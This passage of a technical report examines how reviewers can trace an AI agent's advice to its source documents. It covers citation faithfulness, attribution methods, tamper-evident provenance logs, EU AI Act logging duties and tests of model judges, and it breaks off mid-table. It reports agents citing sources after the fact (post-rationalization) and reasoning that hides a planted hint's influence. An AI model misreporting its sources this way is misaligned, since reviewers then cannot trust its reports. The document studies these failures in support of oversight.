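An out-of-date record can still be useful, for example when someone asks why a policy changed. Suppose the note on the old wiki page, from February 2025, explained that finance was revising the limit because several departments had overspent on orders of $30,000 to $45,000. Whoever updated the page deleted the note, and finance's email gave only the new figure. If a manager now asks the agent why the limit changed, the answer is only in the replaced version of the page.

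| What the agent can search | "Does my $40,000 order need finance's approval?" | "Why did finance lower the limit?" |
|---|---|---|
| All versions, unlabelled | May answer from the old page | Can find the reason |
| Current approved documents only | Correct, if the new limit is among them | Has no record of the reason |
| Current documents by default, with old versions labelled and available on request | Correct, if the new limit is among them | Can find the reason |

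An agent that can read only current documents can at best answer that it doesn't know. It might instead guess a plausible reason, such as a general wish to cut costs, and the manager would have no way to tell the guess from the real reason.

The last option keeps the three decisions separate, but someone must enter the labels and the search software must use them, which Graphiti's default search does not. Sulpovar and colleagues have the parts for such a system. An agent using ContextNest can request an earlier version of a document and compare it with the current one, though their 30 questions did not require it to do so.

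The firm will still have to withhold some records from an agent, because they are confidential or because it has no time to label them. Desai and colleagues recommend that people who select training data document what they excluded and why, as archivists do, and consult the groups affected. The purchasing firm could ask the laboratories which documents they want the agent to read. It could also give the agent a list of the excluded documents that are not themselves secret, with their titles, dates and reasons for exclusion. The agent could then tell the manager that a February 2025 version of the page exists and that finance can open it.

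## Whether a cited source shaped the answer

An agent can cite a page that played no part in its answer, or leave out one that it relied on. A manager at the purchasing firm who doubts the agent's advice will probably begin with its citations. If a cited page backs the advice, the manager may assume that the advice came from that page, even though it may not have.

### Support and influence

A passage supports a claim if a reader finds that it backs the claim, which anyone can check by reading the two texts. A passage influences an answer if removing or changing it would have changed the answer, and checking this usually means running the model again.

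Suppose the agent has the old $50,000 limit in its memory and tells a manager that a $40,000 order doesn't need finance's approval. It then looks for a source to cite and finds the training handout, which gives the same limit. The handout supports the claim, but the agent would have given the same advice without it. If a reviewer corrects only the handout, the next manager may still get the wrong answer.

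A source can also influence an answer without being cited. For example, an agent asked to choose between two suppliers recommends the second and cites that supplier's price list. It would have recommended the first if it hadn't also read an angry complaint about them. The answer doesn't mention the complaint, so a reviewer who checks the price list will find nothing wrong.

To find and fix a flaw, a reviewer therefore needs to know which records influenced the advice, because correcting a record that had no influence leaves the advice unchanged. Advice can also be bad even when a record supports it, as the old wiki page fully supports the $50,000 limit.

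*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on tracing what agents do, classifies an agent's citations as "declared" links. It ranks these as the weakest kind of link because they are only the agent's own report.

### Citations that follow the wording

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues ran an early test of whether cited documents influence answers. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the statement. A model may instead answer from its training and then attach a document that seems to match, which they call post-rationalization.

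Researchers gave Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources, questions from web users and five Wikipedia passages per question. They then took a short cited phrase from each answer, added it to a different document and asked the question again. If citations show where an answer came from, they should not move to a document just because it now contains the phrase. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was chosen at random, 57% if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had earlier cited it for something else.

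In a test by Wallat and colleagues, the model cited an altered document up to 57% of the time. That result is too narrow to support their conclusion that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, because the test didn't measure how often ordinary citations point to a document the model didn't use.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

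When the researchers planted words in a retrieved but uncited passage, the claim's citation moved to that passage in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set that used other web text. It never moved there without the planted words. This control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another claim. The researchers chose these passages because the model had cited them before the change, so the fact that it still cited them somewhere in the answer 79% to 90% of the time afterward doesn't show that the planted words had an effect. When the researchers counted only the citation attached to the same claim, the planted words had an effect in 11% to 20% of cases. Wallat and colleagues had no such control for their 55%.

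Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another explanation for their results. The altered passage contains the claim's words, so a model that cites it might be following the instruction to answer from the passages. This explains the Ledger case poorly, since the four added words don't name the role.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on the web text. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points. However, the agents received five fixed passages and couldn't search, so their citations might be better in normal use.

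### What citation scores measure

Most published scores for citations measure whether the cited source supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that researched questions on the web and wrote reports with citations. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But when another model compared the claims with the cited pages, it found support for only 39% to 77% of the claims.

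Citations became less reliable when models could search longer. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of the links still worked and were relevant, so a reviewer who only glanced at the cited pages would not notice the decline. Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring, which applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even though the citation may have been for only some of them.

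Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites support rates from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search on DeepResearch Bench, a set of research tasks that Onweller and colleagues also drew questions from. On tasks taken from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The systems and judging methods differed, so a score on one test is a poor guide to the score on another.

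The names of scores can also mislead. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that a small model's "faithfulness" score rose from 0.45 to 0.58 when it saw 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400. This score is the share of cited claims that their sources support, so it would be just as high if the model had added every citation after writing the answer.

Onweller and colleagues left out systems that cite a company's internal documents. A company could have staff read a sample of the pages its own system cites to check whether they support the answers, but measuring whether those pages shaped the answers takes more work.

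### Estimating influence by removing text

The simplest method is leave-one-out, which removes one passage at a time and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the score as:

*sᵢ* = log *p*(*Y* | *C*, *X*) − log *p*(*Y* | *C* without *cᵢ*, *X*)

Here *Y* is the answer, *X* is the question, *C* is the set of retrieved passages and *cᵢ* is the passage removed. If removing the wiki page lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.2, the page's score is log(0.9 / 0.2), or about 1.5. The method takes one model call with all the passages and one more with each passage left out, so ten chunks require 11 calls and 98 sentences require 99.

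The score measures the probability of one exact wording, which can fall even if the model would give the same advice in other words. The score therefore doesn't replace comparing the advice itself over several runs.

A cheaper method removes many passages at once. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove a random selection of sentences, record the probability *p* that the model gives to the original answer, and repeat this with other random selections. They then fit a linear model to the results:

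log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Each *v* is 1 if its sentence stays in and 0 if it is removed, *b* is a constant, and each weight *w* estimates one sentence's influence. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which, unlike a probability, isn't limited to values between 0 and 1. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes the weights of unimportant sentences to zero. Usually only a few sentences matter, so this can work with fewer calls than there are sentences. In one example, 32 calls were enough for 98 sentences.

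Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on answers and summaries by two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the sentences with the highest scores and measured how far the answer's probability fell. With 32 calls, ContextCite did as well as or better than leave-one-out and several simpler methods. In a test where the right answer was known, it ranked a malicious instruction planted in the text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

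If the sentences that most influenced an answer don't support its claim, the model may have misread them. In the same study, Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were right when it saw only the most influential sentences than when it saw the whole text.

Later methods need even less computation. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses the results of earlier tests to choose which passages to test next. It reports up to 30% fewer model calls than existing methods, with equal or better accuracy.

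Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all the leave-one-out results with a number of calls that depends on the permitted error, ε, and not on the length of the input. The number grows in proportion to:

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

Halving the permitted error from 0.1 to 0.05 therefore multiplies the number of calls by about 2.3. Liaw and colleagues prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor. The guarantee assumes that the effects of interactions shrink rapidly as more parts of the input are involved. Each call also takes more computation than an ordinary one and needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a company that rents its model usually lacks. The experiments used a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

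All these methods can attribute an answer only to text that the agent read, so they could not trace the delivery company's misleading ranking to the incident reports that nobody wrote.

### When two documents contain the same error

Leave-one-out fails when documents repeat each other. Suppose the wiki page and the training handout both give the old limit. The probability that the agent advises the manager to skip finance's approval is 0.9 if it reads either or both, and 0.2 if it reads neither. Removing either one alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so leave-one-out gives each a credit of zero. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* describes a rule that attributes an answer to the model's training when no passage has a positive score. Under this rule, a reviewer would blame the training for an error that is in both documents.

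The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, avoids this. It adds the documents one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the probability. If the wiki page comes first, it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9. If it comes after the handout, it adds nothing. Its credit is:

½ × (0.9 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.9) = 0.35

The handout also gets 0.35, so the two shares add up to the full difference of 0.7. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) lists adding up to the total among the method's defining properties, along with giving equal credit to documents that contribute equally.

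ContextCite would also give the two copies equal credit, but its linear model adds their effects together. If it were fitted to equal numbers of all four combinations, without LASSO's adjustment, it would predict a probability of 0.38 with neither copy, but the true figure is 0.2.

Shapley values still don't show the reviewer what to correct. Suppose instead that one document gives the limit for standard purchases and another lists laboratory equipment as a standard purchase. The agent skips approval with a probability of 0.9 only if it reads both:

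| | Two copies | Two documents needed together |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability with either one alone | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Probability with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out credit for each | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value for each | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases, but removing one document changes the advice only in the second.

Exact Shapley values also require a lot of computation, because they involve testing every combination of documents. Ten documents have 1,024 combinations, and each additional document doubles the number. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* notes that the calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents.

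A more practical approach is to find the copies and remove them together. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Fact, Many Places*, using questions about long documents with text, tables and charts. Reports often repeat a figure in a summary or another table, and 14 of 26 questions about financial reports had such a copy. When there was a copy, 41% to 56% of the correct answers from four models stayed correct after the researchers hid the passage marked as the source, but not after they hid every known copy. Each model's figure comes from only 25 to 32 questions. Software that searched for copies achieved 78% of the effect of hiding all the copies in the researchers' list.

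This shows whether an answer depends on a fact, but not which copy of the fact the model read. Someone correcting the old limit doesn't need to know which one, as long as they correct every copy.

### When an agent searches several times

A test that removes passages from the final input can miss a document that influenced an earlier step. Suppose the purchasing agent reads the old wiki page, concludes that a $40,000 order needs no approval, and then searches only for suppliers. To save space, the software drops the page from the input before the agent writes its recommendation. Testing the remaining passages can show which supplier's quote affected the recommendation, but not that the wiki page limited the search to suppliers.

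To measure the page's influence, a reviewer has to return to the step where the agent read it, substitute the corrected page and let the agent continue. The agent might then search for finance's approval form instead. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a system that changes a step this way and reruns everything after it many times. Testing every step of a 12-step run, with 20 reruns per step, would take 240 partial runs.

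The reruns can also make a step that has no effect look as important as the decisive one. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives an artificial example with four steps. The second step, a retrieval, determines half of the outcome directly and affects the other half through the fourth step, which follows the retrieval's result 90% of the time. The first and third steps have no effect. If the reviewer redoes the first step and lets all later steps make new random choices, the average outcome changes as much as if the reviewer had redone the retrieval, because the rerun changes the retrieval too.

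Reusing the original random choices in the later steps solves this, so the useless steps score exactly zero. But in about one run in ten, the fourth step originally went against the retrieval. In those runs, the retrieval's direct and indirect effects cancel out, so the retrieval also scores zero. A score of zero from one run therefore doesn't prove that a document had no influence. Mahale derived these results for the artificial example and has not yet tested them on a working agent.

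Another method avoids reruns by comparing what each part of a system received with what it wrote. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) applied it to research systems in which some agents search, others take notes and an "orchestrator" writes the final report. They looked for statements that the input didn't support, reliance on uncited notes, and missing or incomplete citations. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes. The note-taking agent made mistakes in 70.8% of its sampled sentences, though many of these mistakes never reached a report.

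The method's labels matched human judges' labels for 76% of 50 sentences. The method can show a developer where citations get lost, but it assumes that the original sources are sound. If every agent copied and cited the old limit correctly, it would find no mistake.

### Asking the model for its reasons

This testing is necessary because agents can't reliably report which document changed their answer. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* tested whether Llama-3.1-70B could name the document whose removal would change its decision most. The model's choice matched the leave-one-out result for only 26% of 200 questions. Guessing would have matched about 11% of the time, since each question had about nine documents.

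That comparison may be too harsh. Reading all the documents raised this model's average probability of "yes" only from 68.1% to 68.8%, so the most influential document may often have mattered only slightly more than the next. Leave-one-out also underestimates the influence of documents that repeat each other.

Written reasoning can also leave out an influence. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a misleading hint changed a model's answer while its reasoning stayed nearly the same and never mentioned the hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found reasoning that omitted important parts of a decision even when nobody had planted a hint.

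The strongest evidence for trusting stated reasons comes from models trained to reason. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that on five of six tasks, 74% to 88% of the reasoning steps of OpenAI's o4-mini were necessary for its answers. In most general-purpose models, few steps were necessary. Newer models may well resemble o4-mini. But even if an agent needs the step "the limit is $50,000" to reach its answer, the figure could have come from the wiki page, the handout or the agent's own memory.

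An agent's stated reasons still help a reviewer decide what to test first. If the purchasing agent names the wiki page, the reviewer can correct the page and ask the question again several times. If the advice doesn't change, the reviewer should look for copies of the old limit, including any in the agent's memory.

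## Logging which documents an agent read

Before a reviewer can correct a page and ask the agent again, they must know which page the agent read and what it said at the time. Suppose the manager at the purchasing firm asked the agent about the $40,000 order on 12 May 2025, and someone corrected the wiki page in June. A reviewer who opens the page in July will see the $25,000 limit and may conclude that the agent misread it. A log that software writes while the agent works can prevent this mistake, but only if it records which version of the page the agent read.

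### What a log has to contain

This invented record would be enough to reconstruct the advice:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and user | 12 May 2025, 10:42; a laboratory manager |
| Question | Does a $40,000 order of laboratory equipment need finance's approval? |
| Model | Name, exact version and settings |
| Instructions | Purchasing instructions, version 12 (full text on file) |
| Memory read | None |
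| Search | "equipment purchase approval limit", in the index built on 11 May, ten chunks requested |
| Passages returned, in order | (1) Wiki page "Purchasing", version 3, chunk 4; (2) training handout, version 1, chunk 2; and eight others |
| Other tool calls | Supplier catalogue, with the prices it returned |
| Answer | No approval needed, because managers can approve up to $50,000; cites "Purchasing" |
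| Memory written | "Managers can approve purchases up to $50,000" |

The reviewer can see from the version number that the page still had the old limit. The date of the index matters because an index can hold a page's old text after someone has corrected it. The limit didn't come from one of the agent's earlier notes, since the agent read no memory. Finance's email isn't among the ten passages, so the agent never saw it. If the email had been on the list, the firm would need to improve how the agent handles conflicts, not how it searches.

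The instructions belong in the log because they can change what a model does with a document, as they did in Ahmed and colleagues' tests.

When an agent works in several steps, its log needs a separate entry for each call to the model, containing everything the software placed in the model's input. Otherwise, a reviewer couldn't tell whether a wiki page the agent read earlier was still in the input when it wrote its recommendation.

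Even with a complete log of what the agent read, the firm may not be able to get the same answer again, especially if the vendor has withdrawn the version the firm used. The log therefore has to include the answer.

### Linking the entries

A reviewer also needs to know how the entries are connected, for example which later notes and guides repeat the advice. *PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards consortium W3C, provides a common vocabulary for describing this lineage in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a document or an answer. An activity happens over a period of time, as a search does. An agent is anyone or anything that bears some responsibility, so the term covers people and organizations as well as AI agents.

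Three of the standard's relations are enough to describe most of the purchasing case:

- The search *used* the manager's question and the index of 11 May.
- The list of ten chunks *was generated by* the search.
- The chunk with the limit *was derived from* version 3 of the wiki page.
- The model call *used* the question, the instructions and the ten chunks.
- The advice *was generated by* the model call.
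- The memory note *was derived from* the advice.

Other relations connect these things to whoever was responsible for them. The firm could attribute version 3 to the sales employee who wrote it, which would record a little of the page's archival provenance.

The list doesn't show whether the advice was derived from the wiki page, which is what the reviewer most wants to know. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced a painting, but the painting was not derived from that paint. Similarly, the model call used ten chunks, and some of them may have had no influence on the advice. To find out whether the wiki page influenced the advice, someone has to change the page and run the agent again.

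*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents. It treats prompts and responses as entities, and tool runs and model calls as activities. Developers add a short marker to each tool's code and send model calls through a wrapper. The software then records inputs, outputs and model settings automatically.

Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. As the printer builds a part layer by layer, sensors collect data and a physics model predicts the results of different settings for the next layer. An agent using GPT-4o then chooses one. Because each choice feeds into the next, a single error could affect the rest of the part. If the choice for layer 2 looks wrong, an engineer can trace it back to the prompt, the scores and the sensor data, or forward to the later layers it affected.

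The forward search may be more useful to the purchasing firm. Starting from version 3 of the wiki page, it would lead to the agent's memory note and any guide that another agent wrote from that note, even if the guide didn't mention the page. A backward search from the bad advice would narrow the possible sources from the whole corpus to ten passages, but it wouldn't show which of them led to the advice.

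Souza and colleagues showed that their system can answer such questions about a workflow that imitates the printer's. They used an imitation because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still in development. They did not measure whether the system helps people find errors faster or more often.

### Checking that nobody has changed the text

A version number helps only if the text stored under it is still the text that the agent read. ContextNest, the document software that Sulpovar and colleagues describe, checks this with hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing a single character produces a completely different code. ContextNest uses a standard function, SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that it gives the same code. For version *n* of a document, the software calculates:

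*hₙ* = SHA-256(*hₙ₋₁* : *cₙ* : *n* : editor : time)

Here *cₙ* is the hash of the version's content and *hₙ₋₁* is the result for the previous version, so each result depends on the whole history before it. Suppose the wiki page has the $50,000 limit in version 3 and the $25,000 limit in version 4. If someone later changed version 3 to hide the old figure, the recalculated results for both versions would no longer match the stored ones. Changing the editor's name or the date would have the same effect.

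ContextNest also creates a checkpoint whenever someone publishes a document. The checkpoint lists the current version and chain hash of every published document, and includes a hash that links it to the previous checkpoint. The log of each document access includes the checkpoint number, so an auditor can rebuild the set of documents that were published at the time. The auditor could see whether a document with the new limit was available when the agent failed to find it. To save space, the software stores every tenth version in full and only the changes for the versions in between.

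Matching hashes are strong evidence that nobody has altered a text, but Sulpovar and colleagues acknowledge that someone with permission to write to the files can change both the text and the hashes. If that person also recalculated every later hash and checkpoint, there would be no mismatch. A company can guard against this by giving copies of recent checkpoint hashes to someone outside the team that manages the documents, such as an auditor. Sulpovar and colleagues plan to test six kinds of tampering but have not yet reported results. They expect the software to detect five of them by design and make no prediction for the sixth, in which someone makes matching edits to two related histories.

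The hashes help establish that a document is authentic, but they can't show that its contents are correct. Finance's memo with the mistyped limit would pass every check, and so would an outdated wiki page.

For each document, ContextNest's log records the address, version, checkpoint, author, last edit and time of access. It omits the manager's question, the model and the answer, which the firm also needs. The log would work best alongside a system such as PROV-AGENT, which records prompts and responses but does not by itself keep old versions of the firm's documents.

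Information from outside the document store, such as a supplier's current prices, is harder to preserve. ContextNest's basic log keeps only a hash of the data the agent received. An auditor who has a copy of the data can check that it matches the hash, but can't recover lost data from the hash. The specification therefore includes an option to keep the data itself, for 30 days by default.

### Why rerunning the search is not enough

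A company could try to save space by logging only the search terms and running the search again when someone asks about the advice. Sulpovar and colleagues tested whether repeated searches return the same documents, using a collection of 1,060 made by filling in ten templates for each of 106 fictional services. They ran 50 queries 20 times each with three methods. Keyword search and selection by label returned the same documents every time, but vector search returned different documents on repeated runs of 40 of the 50 queries.

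They used HNSW, a common kind of vector search. Comparing a question with every text in a large corpus is slow, so an HNSW index links each text to some similar ones, and the search follows those links towards the best matches. The search can miss a good match, and the links depend on the order in which documents entered the index.

To measure how much two lists of results had in common, the researchers divided the number of documents in both lists by the number in either:

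*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Identical lists score 1. Vector search returned three documents at a time, and two such lists that share two documents score 2/4 = 0.5. The average score was 0.611, so two runs of the same query typically shared about two of their three documents. The worst query scored 0.210, which means its runs shared about one.

The researchers designed the test to bring out these differences. They rebuilt the index after every five runs with the documents in a new random order, switched between the rebuilt indexes, and used a faster but less thorough search setting. The result shows that rebuilding an index can change the search results even when every document stays the same, but not that an index left alone changes its answers from one minute to the next. How often this happens at a real company is unknown, and a more thorough search would probably make it less common.

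Keyword search wouldn't solve the problem either. A reviewer who repeated the agent's search in July would be searching July's documents, including the corrected wiki page. To reproduce the original search, the reviewer would need the documents, index and settings from 12 May. Logging the ten passages when the search returns them is much simpler.

### What existing systems record

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works by Wang and colleagues, found that most systems record only part of what an agent does. Systems that check citations link claims to retrieved passages but mostly ignore tools and memory. Safety systems follow information into tool calls, for instance to check whether an email address came from the user or from a web page. Memory systems typically record what an agent stored and retrieved, but none of those in the survey fully handles conflicts between memories.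 General monitoring systems, such as AgentOps and AgentTrace, log many kinds of events but often leave it unclear which event affected which.

The monitoring and provenance systems that Wang and colleagues compared also have no reported protection against later changes to their logs. Wang and colleagues' tables don't include ContextNest, which has such protection.

They also catalogued 25 sets of tests for agents and related systems. None covers the whole chain from the evidence, through tools and memory, to the answer and the repair of any error. For example, neither of the two memory benchmarks tests whether a memory can be traced to its source. There is also no agreed way to measure whether a log is complete, because anything the software failed to record is missing from the log. The most practical test would compare a product's log with an exhaustive one from a specially built system.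 A company buying logging software can't yet look up a score for how well a product traces bad advice to a document.

The survey is not exhaustive, so a suitable benchmark could exist outside its catalogue. Wang and colleagues started with 15 works and followed citations from those. They also rated everything themselves, without an independent second rater.

Wang and colleagues still give useful advice on what to log. They recommend logging each step but not each token, because even the most detailed log can't show that an answer depended on a page. They recommend spending the rest of the budget on making runs replayable and on having people judge whether sources support claims.

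### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. An agent that recommends which employees to promote would probably be covered, but one that answers questions about purchasing limits probably would not. Other systems are high-risk under Annex I because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

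Three articles set out the main duties:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and major changes, and to monitoring the system in use.
- Article 19 requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market, to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless another law says otherwise.
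- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system, and requires them to monitor how it works.

None of these duties applies yet. Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged, but it allows limits on Articles 12 and 19 for some regulated products if product law already offers at least equal protection.

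The Act doesn't explicitly require a log to identify document versions. *Record-keeping*, an online guide to the Act, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The guide interprets Article 12 as calling for a unique identifier for each training or reference dataset, a much broader unit than one version of a wiki page. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Those logs must record which database the system checked, but the list doesn't mention the database's version.

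The duty arguably still extends to document versions in some cases. If an outdated document could lead a promotion agent to treat employees unfairly, retrieving that document is an event relevant to identifying a risk. A log that recorded only "searched the HR wiki" would not help anyone identify that risk. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, goes further, arguing that even logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight.

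The technical standards may specify how much detail the logs need. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers quality management. Until there is more guidance, a company that wants to investigate bad advice should log document versions whether or not the law requires it. It may also need to keep the logs for longer than six months. If the purchasing firm deleted its May 2025 log in November, an auditor who questioned the order the following February would have no log to examine.

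### Storage, privacy and confidentiality

Storing the full text of the chunks an agent retrieves takes little space. Suppose staff ask an agent 1,000 questions a day, and it retrieves 50 chunks of 512 tokens for each. At about four characters per token, that is roughly 100 kilobytes per question, or 37 gigabytes a year, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Saving the full input of every model call could take many times more space, because the same chunks are repeated across calls. Logging only an identifier and a hash for each chunk, about 100 characters in total, would take about 2 gigabytes a year.

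Privacy and confidentiality are harder to manage, because a log that includes the retrieved text contains a second copy of the company's most-used documents. Souza and colleagues' software saves whole prompts and lets users search them through a chat tool. If finance used a similar system to ask about its confidential draft of next year's limits, anyone with access to the log might be able to read the draft. The log also shows what each employee asked, so a manager could use it to monitor staff as well as check the agent. ContextNest's design leaves protecting the documents' confidentiality to whoever runs the software.

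Logging identifiers and hashes avoids much of this copying. A reviewer would then open the document through the system that holds it, under that system's access rules. This works only if the system keeps old versions, as ContextNest does. The question, the answer and the agent's memory notes also need protection, because they may repeat confidential details.

Keeping every old version can also conflict with an organization's duty to delete personal data it no longer needs. The 2026 amendment confirms that EU data protection law still applies to personal data handled under the AI Act. If a company erases an employee's file, a log that points to the file will still show that the agent read it, but nobody can check whether the file supported the advice. If the log contains the file's text, the company has to find and erase that copy too.

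## Whether reviewers can trace a recommendation and find the flaw

Logs and citations don't find errors, but they give a reviewer somewhere to look. The case for relying on them has four premises:

1. The system records the sources that the agent read.
2. The recorded sources are the ones that shaped the answer.
3. A reviewer who opens those sources can see the flaw.
4. Reviewers do open them.

A log that keeps document versions can record what the agent read. Citations often don't show which source shaped the answer, but a reviewer can find out by changing a document and running the agent again. No log can guarantee that the flaw is visible in the records or that reviewers will look for it.

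### What a reviewer can see in a source

A reviewer who checks the purchasing agent's advice against the old wiki page will approve it, because the page looks the same as it did when the limit was right. Only finance's email shows that the page is out of date, and the page doesn't link to that email.

Opening the source works better when the record is sound and the agent misread it:

| What went wrong | What the reviewer finds in the source | What else the reviewer needs |
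|---|---|---|
| The agent gave a manager in Boston the Singapore limit | A heading that names Singapore | Nothing |
| The agent read the wiki page and finance's email, and followed the page | Two different limits | To know which one has authority |
| The agent found only the stale wiki page | A clear rule that matches the advice | Finance's email |
| Finance mistyped the new limit in a signed memo | A signed memo that matches the advice | A second record from finance |
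| Staff at one depot reported few of their incidents | Six true reports | A separate count, such as a first-aid log |

When a record is wrong, it matches the recommendation based on it, so reading it carefully can make a reviewer more confident in a bad recommendation. The depots are the hardest case because the flaw is 16 reports that nobody wrote. Even a perfect log would list only the 24 true reports that the agent read, leaving the reviewer nothing else to check.

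### Testing model reviewers on outdated documents

A company could have a second model check the recommendation, since that model can open every source. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether such models detect that an answer cites a document that no longer applies. They used RFCs, the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards, because the publisher records which RFC replaced which. In 2008, for example, RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821 as the standard for sending email.

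For each of 48 replacements, they asked which document specified a technology on a given date and wrote one wrong answer and two correct ones. They added another correct answer about a similar pair of documents:

| The answer cites | Date in the question | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The old document | After the replacement | No |
| The new document | After the replacement | Yes |
| The old document | Before the replacement existed | Yes |
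| An older document that a newer one updated but did not replace | After the update | Yes |

The correct answers show which models take shortcuts. A model that objects to every old citation will catch the wrong answer, but it will also reject the same citation for the earlier date, when it was correct. A model that objects whenever a newer document exists will reject the updated document, even though it is still in force.

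The models saw the title, date and abstract of both documents. Shah and colleagues removed any sentence in the abstracts that stated the replacement, so the models usually had to infer it. A wrong answer counted as caught only if the model gave replacement as its reason. These are the results out of 48, where a false alarm means wrongly calling a document replaced or not yet published:

| Model | Wrong answers caught | False alarms, new document | False alarms, earlier date | False alarms, updated document |
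|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In a pilot study, Qwen2.5-32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations but also objected to 43 of the 48 that were correct for their date. Without the earlier-date answers, these false alarms would have gone unnoticed. Adding two worked examples to the model's instructions cut them to 5.

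Some false alarms on updated documents are defensible, because the newer document introduced a new version of the same protocol. The models also raised objections that had nothing to do with dates. Gemini found fault with 22 of the 48 answers that cited the right, new document. Shah and colleagues suspect that the questions provoked these objections by using the old document's title, but a person reading every objection would still have many to dismiss.

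The models seem to have taken similar titles as evidence that one document had replaced another. Every updated document they wrongly flagged had nearly the same title as the newer one. They caught 29 to 33 of the 33 outdated citations when the old and new titles nearly matched, but only 2 to 13 of 15 when the titles differed. Such a reviewer might notice that a new edition of a purchasing policy replaces the old one, but miss that an email titled "Housekeeping" does too.

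#### When the reviewer also has an amendment record

Companies can give a model reviewer an amendment record, a list of which document replaced which and when. With a correct record, the models caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. False alarms on updated documents fell to 4 for Claude and to none for the others. But a simple program that looked up each citation in the list would have caught all 48 with no false alarms.

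Real amendment records have gaps, so Shah and colleagues removed half of the replacements from the list. For those 24, the record now described the old document as "in force". The models still had both documents in front of them, but caught far fewer of the outdated citations:

| Model | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
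|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

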